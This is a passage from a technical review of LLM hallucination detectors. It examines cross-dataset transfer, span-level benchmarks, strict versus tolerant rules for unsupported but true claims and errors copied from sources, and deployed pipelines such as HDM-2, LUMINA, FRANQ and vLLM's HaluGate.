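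A detector can also fail when the subject changes. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) followed up on a finding that under 0.1% of the neurons in a model's feed-forward networks can predict whether its answer will be wrong. Vaddi and Vaddi scored each neuron by its activation multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights, and trained a separate classifier for each of six subjects: general knowledge, law, finance, science, morality and computer code. Across five small models, AUROC over whole answers averaged 0.783 on the subject a classifier was trained on and 0.563 on the others.

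Some transfers were worse than chance. In one model, the classifier for code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral questions, so the neurons that indicated wrong answers about code indicated right answers about morality. Law and science were the exception, with AUROCs of about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects involve structured reasoning, but a simpler explanation may be that both test sets are multiple choice. The study counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misjudged sentiment in a financial headline, so it tests transfer between tasks more than transfer between unfaithful and non-factual text.

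CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) found similar problems earlier in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* They trained probes on Llama-2-13B for three tasks that give the model a source: news summaries, dialogue based on a supplied fact, and restaurant descriptions. The probe trained on restaurant descriptions had an answer-level F1 of 0.86 on that task. Probes trained on the other two tasks scored 0.71 and 0.06 on it, and the higher score is about what flagging every answer would get.

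The researchers concluded that their probes don't transfer between tasks, but on summaries, probes trained on other tasks did almost as well as the one trained on summaries. The probes trained on dialogue and restaurants scored 0.67 and 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the summary probe. Flagging every summary would score about 0.43.

### Span detectors across tasks

Most of these experiments score whole answers. *SHAM-Bench* compares detectors by the words they flag, on both source-based and closed-book answers. For closed-book answers, its creators had GPT-5 retrieve evidence and gave this to the detectors. The detectors are therefore always checking a source, even when the model that wrote the answer had none. This table gives span-level F1 for LettuceDetect, for a ModernBERT detector trained on PsiloQA, and for GPT-5-mini with a prompt:

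| Test set | LettuceDetect | PsiloQA detector | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth questions | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| RAGTruth summaries | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| FaithBench summaries | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Older BBC summaries | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Mu-SHROOM (closed-book) | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| FAVA-Bench (closed-book) | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Biographies (closed-book) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

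LettuceDetect's scores depend at least as much on the dataset as on whether the model that wrote the text had a source. Its score falls from 0.70 to 0.31 between two sets of summaries, and it does better on closed-book Mu-SHROOM than on FaithBench, where the model had a source. It does worst on biographies. Poor retrieval can't fully explain this, since GPT-5-mini scored 0.53 with the same evidence, so a failure to transfer to closed-book errors may also contribute.

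The scoring exaggerates some of these differences. *SHAM-Bench* averages F1 over answers and reports F1 even for answers without hallucinations, so a detector apparently gets a perfect score on a clean answer if it flags nothing. Most RAGTruth answers to questions are clean, so a detector that never flags anything would score well there but very poorly on any set where nearly every answer has an error. This probably explains why LettuceDetect scores 0.83 in *SHAM-Bench* but 0.64 on RAGTruth questions in the comparison by Su and colleagues.

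The PsiloQA detector has the opposite bias. About 96% of its training examples contain a hallucination, and it flags something in almost every answer. This is why its F1 on RAGTruth questions is only 0.07. The detector could in theory recognise errors well and still get this score because it predicts far too many of them. A higher threshold might recover much of the lost F1. AUROC would help to show whether it would, but *SHAM-Bench* reports only F1, precision and recall.

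The datasets also differ in label quality. GPT-5-mini completely missed about a quarter of the annotated spans, and GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of these misses to labelling errors. No person checked this judgement, and one OpenAI model may be biased in favour of another. But even if the true share were half as large, small differences between datasets would be hard to interpret.

### Detectors that miss contradictions

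Detectors can also have difficulty transferring between the two kinds of unfaithful text, contradictions and unsupported additions. To test this, Ivanov and colleagues took detectors trained on several other datasets and ran them on replies based on tool output. The figures are span-level F1 in percent. The last column covers replies that claim or offer an action no available tool can perform.

| Model and training data | Contradiction | Unsupported addition | Missing tool |
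|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, RAGTruth | 10.7 | 55.2 | 66.8 |
| ModernBERT-large, PsiloQA | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| ModernBERT-large, tool replies | 59.3 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, RAGTruth | 22.1 | 54.8 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, PsiloQA | 41.2 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, tool replies | 71.8 | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Lookback Lens, news summaries | 0.4 | 43.2 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 51.0 | 68.9 | 77.5 |

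ModernBERT does almost as well on additions when trained on RAGTruth as when trained on tool replies (55 against 64), but it finds hardly any contradictions (11 against 59). A general failure to cope with tool output can't explain the gap, because the dataset and the model are the same in both columns. The model can also learn to find contradictions, as its score of 59 after training on tool replies shows. The most likely cause is that RAGTruth contains far more additions than contradictions. Lookback Lens shows an even larger gap, as one would expect from a method that relies on low attention to the source.

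Span length may explain part of the gap. The contradictions in this dataset are often single numbers or names, while a missing-tool error can be a whole sentence, and a detector that marks roughly the right area gets more credit for a long span. But this would lower the scores for contradictions in every row, and the gap is much smaller after training on tool replies.

Training on errors in closed-book answers, such as those in PsiloQA, may teach a detector to find contradictions of a source. PsiloQA's typical error is a wrong date or name that conflicts with the withheld passage. With Qwen3.5-2B, PsiloQA training gave an F1 of 41 on contradictions, compared with 22 for RAGTruth training. But with ModernBERT, PsiloQA training was useless on all three types of error, so transfer depends on the model as well as the data.

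CH-Wang and colleagues had already found the same pattern in 2023. Their probes detected additions more easily than contradictions at every layer of the model, in news summaries where people had deliberately inserted errors. These results were for whole summaries.

Agnimo and colleagues found less of a divide. On RAGTruth, estimators ranked much the same on contradictions as on unsupported additions. An estimator that was relatively good at detecting one tended to be relatively good at detecting the other, though one type may still be harder to detect. The similar rankings count somewhat against the idea that each type of error has its own internal signature. Rankings changed far more between tasks than between types of error within RAGTruth.

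### Separating the kind from the dataset

Detectors lose accuracy on datasets unlike the ones they were trained on, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the kind of hallucination. LettuceDetect's token-level AUROC falls by 0.35 from one source-based dataset to another, which leaves it only 0.11 above chance. A closed-book dataset could lower it much further only by pushing the detector below chance, as happens on ConflictQA. When a study uses one dataset for each kind, differences in subject, answer length, annotators and error rate can produce the same drop as a difference in kind.

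A study could separate these causes by training a detector on one of four datasets, two source-based and two closed-book, and testing it on the other three. The drop in score on the dataset of the same kind would show the effect of changing datasets, and any further drop on the other two would show the effect of changing the kind. In an invented example, a detector trained on a source-based dataset scores 0.90 on that dataset, 0.75 on the other source-based one and an average of 0.70 on the closed-book ones. Here, 0.15 of the loss comes from the change of dataset and 0.05 from the change of kind. With only two datasets per kind, a difference of 0.05 could easily be due to which datasets the researchers picked.

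A more tightly controlled experiment would extend the method of Ridder and colleagues to older facts that the models have had a chance to learn. The same model would answer each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once without, so that only the source would differ. Annotators would need to label both sets of answers under the same guidelines. The researchers would also have to match the two sets for length and for the share of hallucinated tokens, because a model makes fewer mistakes when it has the right passage.

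A test should also label and score individual tokens. The ConflictQA test, the 46 uncertainty estimators, and the studies by Hajji, Dubanowska, Vaddi and their colleagues all score whole answers. *SHAM-Bench* and Ivanov and colleagues do score the flagged words, but their detectors always have a source or retrieved evidence. Obeso and colleagues came closest to a token-level test across kinds. They trained a probe on closed-book answers and ran it on source-based ones, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.76. None of these studies ran the reverse test, which would score a source-checking detector token by token on closed-book answers with no evidence.

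## What should a detector flag when the source and the facts disagree?

Even a perfect detector needs a policy for *true additions*, which are correct statements that the source doesn't support, and *copied errors*, which are false statements that the source supports. A source-checking detector flags true additions and passes copied errors, while a fact-checker does the reverse. The right choice depends on what the reader will use the answer for.

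Suppose a lawyer asks for a summary of an English lease, and the model adds that the landlord must protect the deposit in a government-approved scheme. The law does require this, but the lease doesn't say so, and the lawyer wants the addition flagged. If the lease misstates the law, the summary should repeat the misstatement, because the lawyer needs to know it is there.

A doctor reading a summary of a patient's notes wants a detector to flag both unsupported additions and dangerous errors copied from the notes. If the notes list type 2 diabetes and the model adds that the patient takes metformin, the addition is plausible and may be true, but no reference work can confirm it for this patient. If the notes list methotrexate for arthritis as a daily dose, the doctor wants a warning even though the summary repeats the notes faithfully, because patients take it weekly and a daily dose can kill.

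Someone asking a general assistant about a bridge mostly wants the truth. True details missing from the source are welcome, and an error copied from a bad web page is as harmful as one the model made up.

| Use | True addition | Copied error |
|---|---|---|
| Contract summary | Flag | Leave in the summary, perhaps with a note |
| Medical record summary | Flag | Flag |
| General assistant | Leave | Flag |

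### Strict and tolerant rules

The strict rule is to flag everything the source doesn't support. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) adopts this rule and excludes outside knowledge. It treats detection as a traceability problem, in which every claim should lead back to a passage. A reader can then audit the answer without knowing the subject.

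The tolerant rule accepts additions if they are true. Maynez and colleagues defended it for summaries, arguing that people who write them naturally draw on background knowledge. A good sports report, for example, reflects an understanding of the game. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the rule to RAG and argued that only factual errors should count as hallucinations.

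*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) uses a similar rule for open-domain questions. Its labelling prompt tells the judge not to mark an answer as hallucinated merely because it contains information that the reference answer lacks. Allowing extra information is easier to defend there than for a lease, since nobody expects a short reference answer to contain every relevant fact.

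The choice of rule can greatly change a detector's score. Suppose a set of answers contains 1,000 checkable spans. The source supports 900, all true. Of the other 100, 60 are true and 40 are false.

| Detector | Strict rule | Tolerant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flags all 100 unsupported spans | Precision 100%, recall 100% | Precision 40%, recall 100% |
| Flags only the 40 false spans | Precision 100%, recall 40% | Precision 100%, recall 100% |

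Each detector scores perfectly under one rule and poorly under the other. Neither rule covers errors copied from the source, because both apply only to unsupported spans. If 20 of the 900 supported spans were false, a fact-checker would count 60 errors, and the detector that flags all unsupported spans would catch only the 40 in unsupported spans, a recall of 67%.

### How many additions are true?

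These invented proportions are fairly close to an early measurement. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) labelled 2,838 entities, such as names, dates and numbers, in 800 of BART's summaries of BBC articles. BART was then one of the best summarisation models. The articles supported 67.7% of the entities. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, and 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify. The rest misused material from the article.

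Slightly over half of the additions were true. In one case, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Maynez and colleagues had found over 90% of additions erroneous, but their factuality labels were coarser and most of their systems were weaker than BART.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector to separate true additions from false ones. For each entity, it uses one probability from a model that is given only the rest of the summary and another from a model that is also given the article. An article about Mr Juncker and asylum quotas makes "European Commission President" likely even though the phrase never appears in it. A false entity tends to get a low probability from both models. The detector compares the two probabilities, and whether the entity appears in the article, with the same features of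 20 similar labelled entities.

It judged whether entities were factual with 91.0% accuracy, compared with 81.3% for a rule that treats everything missing from the article as false. But when sorting entities into supported, true addition and false addition, it caught only 56% of the false additions, with a precision of 71%. Flagging every addition would have caught all the false ones, but with a precision of 49%.

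### Benign hallucinations

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) labels acceptable hallucinations separately from unwanted ones. Eleven annotators marked hallucinated spans in 660 summaries, which ten models generated from 66 passages. A span is "benign" if it is clearly a hallucination but is supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, so that a reader would accept it. Any other clear hallucination is "unwanted", and a span is "questionable" if people could disagree about whether it is a hallucination.

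The next table gives the share of each model's summaries with at least one such span, and the model's rank among the ten.

| Model | Unwanted only | All three labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1st) | 65.6% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2nd) | 62.3% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4th) | 83.6% (joint 7th) |
| Phi-3 Mini | 63.9% (7th) | 78.7% (5th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate is 15 points lower than Phi-3 Mini's if only unwanted spans count, but five points higher if all spans count. With about 60 summaries per model, a five-point gap is only three summaries, but the 20-point swing between the two ways of counting is hard to attribute to chance. The rates are unusually high because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which automatic detectors often disagreed.

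Annotators found the tolerant categories harder to apply. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.75 for telling unwanted hallucinations from consistent summaries. It fell to 0.68 when benign cases were grouped with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third class. Annotators reached these levels after discussing their differences; in the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

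The definitions also don't settle how to label a true summary that contradicts its source. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage stating that water has a smell and a summary stating that water is odourless. The summary is true, which suggests "benign", but it also meets one of their two definitions of "unwanted" because it contradicts the passage. A true correction is harder to label than a true addition because accepting it means overruling the source.

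The best of the 12 detectors tested had a balanced accuracy of 58%, where guessing gives 50%. The passages were chosen to be difficult, which explains much of this result, but the scoring also counted benign spans as sound, so a strict detector lost points for correctly flagging them. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) later reported 71.9% for a prompted model with 7 billion parameters.

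### Checking the source, then common knowledge

HDM-2, a detector from the company AIMon Labs, applies the tolerant rule automatically. Paudel, Lyzhov and colleagues (2025), in *HalluciNot*, describe three steps:

1. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B model compares the answer with the source and scores every token.
2. The system pools the token scores in each sentence, for example by taking the maximum, and selects the sentences above a threshold.
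3. A probe on the original model's hidden states scores the selected sentences against common knowledge.

In an example used for HDM-2, the source lists the members of Metallica, with Lars Ulrich as the drummer. An answer adds that the band comes from the USA. The source doesn't support this, but the common-knowledge check clears it. If the answer says Canada instead, HDM-2 flags the sentence. It also flags "Lars Ulrich is a guitarist".

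HDM-2 passes errors copied from the source because its common-knowledge check covers only sentences that fail the source check. Paudel and colleagues give the source priority because companies' documents are often newer or more specific than what a model learned in training. But if the common-knowledge check can clear any sentence that failed the source check, it can also clear one that contradicts the source. For example, if a contract requires 60 days' notice and a summary gives the more usual 30, the common-knowledge check wouldn't help catch the error and could clear it.

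HDM-2 had an F1 of 85.0% for whole answers on RAGTruth but caught only 69% of the hallucinated summaries. Its common-knowledge check had a balanced accuracy of 80.4% on TruthfulQA and 71.7% on the company's own HDMBench, compared with 49.9% and 67.1% for GPT-4o. The comparison favors HDM-2, which had trained on other examples from both datasets. The prompt for GPT-4o also told it to reject obscure or disputed statements, which is a different task from rejecting false ones. GPT-4o still did better on a third dataset, which consists of short, simple statements, with a balanced accuracy of 92.1% against HDM-2's 87.3%.

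### Weighing the source against parametric knowledge

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, also use two signals, but neither is a check of the facts. Their score for each token is

H = λI − (1 − λ)E, with λ = 0.5.

The score E measures how much the model uses the source. The model processes the answer once with the retrieved documents and once with unrelated ones, and E is the distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities. The score I measures how much the model uses its parametric knowledge. It is high when the final prediction emerges only in the later layers, which Yeh and colleagues take as a sign that the model is adding its own information.

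In an invented example, a copied error with E = 0.6 and I = 0.2 scores −0.20. An addition with E = 0.1 and I = 0.7 scores 0.30, whether or not it is true. LUMINA therefore follows the strict rule, even though it takes parametric knowledge into account.

Over whole answers, the detector from Yeh and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86 on RAGTruth and 0.92 to 0.99 on HalluRAG, depending on the model. ReDeEP, which uses a similar idea, had 0.73 to 0.81 on RAGTruth and 0.68 to 0.79 on HalluRAG. Yeh and colleagues then had GPT-5 classify 50 false alarms and 50 misses from RAGTruth. It attributed 32% of the false alarms to wrong labels and 24% to poor documents, which push the model to use its own knowledge. Of the misses, 64% were summaries in which a contradiction sat among mostly faithful text and was hidden by averaging scores across the answer.

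The method assumes that the documents are correct and sufficient. Yeh and colleagues tested whether they need to be sufficient by deleting up to 30% of their sentences, and results held up for three of four models. The test didn't add false statements to the documents, so it doesn't show how the method handles errors that a model copies from them.

FRANQ, the method from Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, does estimate whether a claim is true:

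P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

For long answers, a text-alignment model estimates P(faithful), the probability that a claim is faithful to the passages. P(true | faithful) comes from the probability the language model gave the claim with the passages in the prompt, and P(true | unfaithful) comes from the probability it gives the claim with the passages removed. Both conditional estimates are calibrated on labelled examples.

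Suppose a model copies an error from a source passage, and the resulting claim has P(faithful) = 0.95. The model assigns the claim a probability of 0.9 with the passage in the prompt and 0.2 without it. The formula gives 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.87, so the system does not flag the error. If the system uses the probability without the passage in both terms, the result is 0.20, and it flags the error.

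Fadeeva and colleagues made essentially this change when they tested short answers based on corrupted sources. GPT-4o rewrote half of the passages to include plausible errors, such as a wrong date or place. On a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is ideal, the alignment model alone scored −0.03 at choosing which answers to reject, semantic entropy scored 0.45, and FRANQ scored 0.48. As one would expect, checking answers against the source did not help catch errors in the source itself. FRANQ's small lead came after its designers had adapted it to a problem they knew about, but in practice a detector's users would not be told that half the passages were wrong.

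### A deployed pipeline

HaluGate, the detector from vLLM, leaves much of the policy to the developer. It works as follows:

1. A classifier reads the prompt and decides whether it calls for facts. If it doesn't, as with a request for a poem, the answer passes unchecked.
2. If the prompt calls for facts but no tool has supplied a source, HaluGate skips detection and marks the answer as unverified.
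3. If there is a source, a token-level detector modelled on LettuceDetect flags tokens that score above 0.8 and joins them into spans.
4. An entailment model compares each span with the source. It marks a contradiction as an error and an unsupported span as unverifiable, and it removes the flag if the source does support the span.

The developer decides whether a flag adds a warning to the response's metadata, inserts one into the text, blocks the answer or is only logged. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) describes setting this separately for each type of request, so a contract tool and a general chatbot on the same system could follow different rules.

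The token detector alone has an F1 of 59% and misses nearly half of the hallucinations. The entailment step can remove false alarms but cannot find the hallucinations the detector missed, and vLLM gives no score for the full pipeline. vLLM also tried using a single model to both flag tokens and name the problem, but its F1 was 21.7%.

The opening classifier, which decides whether a prompt needs a check, can also let hallucinations through. vLLM lists a request to debug Python code as an example of a prompt that needs no check, yet answers about code often contain invented functions. Errors copied from the source pass too, because every later step relies on that source.

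### One score or two?

A system could score each span as w × u + (1 − w) × f, where u is 1 if the span is unsupported and f is 1 if it is false. A true claim that the source doesn't contain then scores w, and an error copied from the source scores 1 − w. A contract tool should rank the true claim higher, which requires w above 0.5, but a general assistant should rank the copied error higher, which requires w below 0.5. No fixed weight suits both, and at w = 0.5 the two cases get the same score.

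A product with a single purpose needs only one score, but a system with several uses should keep separate scores for agreement with the source and agreement with the facts until it is clear which use applies.

Whether the source or outside evidence takes priority should depend on the claim. Only the lease can settle what the lease requires, and only the patient's records can settle which drugs the doctor prescribed. For a bridge's opening year, good outside evidence should outrank a web page. With private records, outside knowledge can only raise a suspicion, as with the methotrexate dose.

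A model can avoid some conflicts by attributing the claim to its source. In the earlier bridge example, "The bridge opened in 1923" repeats the source's error, but "the document gives the opening year as 1923" is both faithful and true. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tries to handle the conflict during generation by adjusting how the model chooses tokens.

### When to abstain, and what to show

A detector should return "not checked" when it lacks the reference it needs. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a standard faithfulness metric scored answers with retrieved passages at 0.89 to 0.90 out of 1, but scored answers with no passages at 0.978. The metric checks for contradictions of the source, and the answers with no passages had no source to contradict.

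The same applies to the fact check: if a search finds nothing about a claim, the result should be "undetermined", not "false".

The reader doesn't need to see either score. A short message can give the reason for a flag:

| Source check | Fact check | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | True or undetermined | None |
| Supported | Probably false | The document may be wrong about this |
| Contradicted | Any result | The document gives something different |
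| Not mentioned | True | This is not from the document |
| Not mentioned | Undetermined | Nothing found to support this |
| Not mentioned | Probably false | This is not from the document and is probably false |
| No source | Undetermined | Not checked |

A general assistant could hide the message "This is not from the document", while a contract tool would always show it. When the document contradicts the answer, the message should link to the contradicting passage, because the answer may still be correct.

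### Confusion and cost

One objection is that two scores confuse people and require twice the resources. Messages should reduce the confusion, but this is a guess because none of the papers behind these systems tested displays on readers. Too many kinds of warning could also lead people to ignore them all.

How much the system has to check depends on which errors it has to catch. To separate true additions from false ones, it needs to fact-check only the unsupported spans, as HDM-2 does with sentences. In the earlier example, that is 100 spans out of 1,000. FRANQ takes longer because it assesses every claim both ways. It added 1.7 seconds to the 2.2 seconds the model took to write a short answer.

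Skipping prompts that don't call for facts appears to save HaluGate less time than vLLM claims. The opening classifier takes 12 milliseconds and the remaining steps about 64. vLLM estimates that 35% of prompts don't call for facts. If all the others come with a source, the average is 12 + 0.65 × 64 = 54 milliseconds, which is 16% less than running the remaining steps on every prompt without the classifier. vLLM claims a 72.2% gain in efficiency, which is hard to reconcile with its 35% estimate.

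The objection is largely right for copied errors, because the system must also fact-check the 900 supported spans, and most of the resulting warnings could be wrong. Suppose 20 of these spans are false, and the fact check catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the true ones. It then flags 16 copied errors and 44 true statements, for a precision of 27%. When Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues used a GPT-4o model with web search to label claims, only about 40% of its "false" or "unverifiable" verdicts were correct. A system could require stronger evidence before it contradicts a source, or check supported claims only where a mistake would be dangerous, such as in drug doses.
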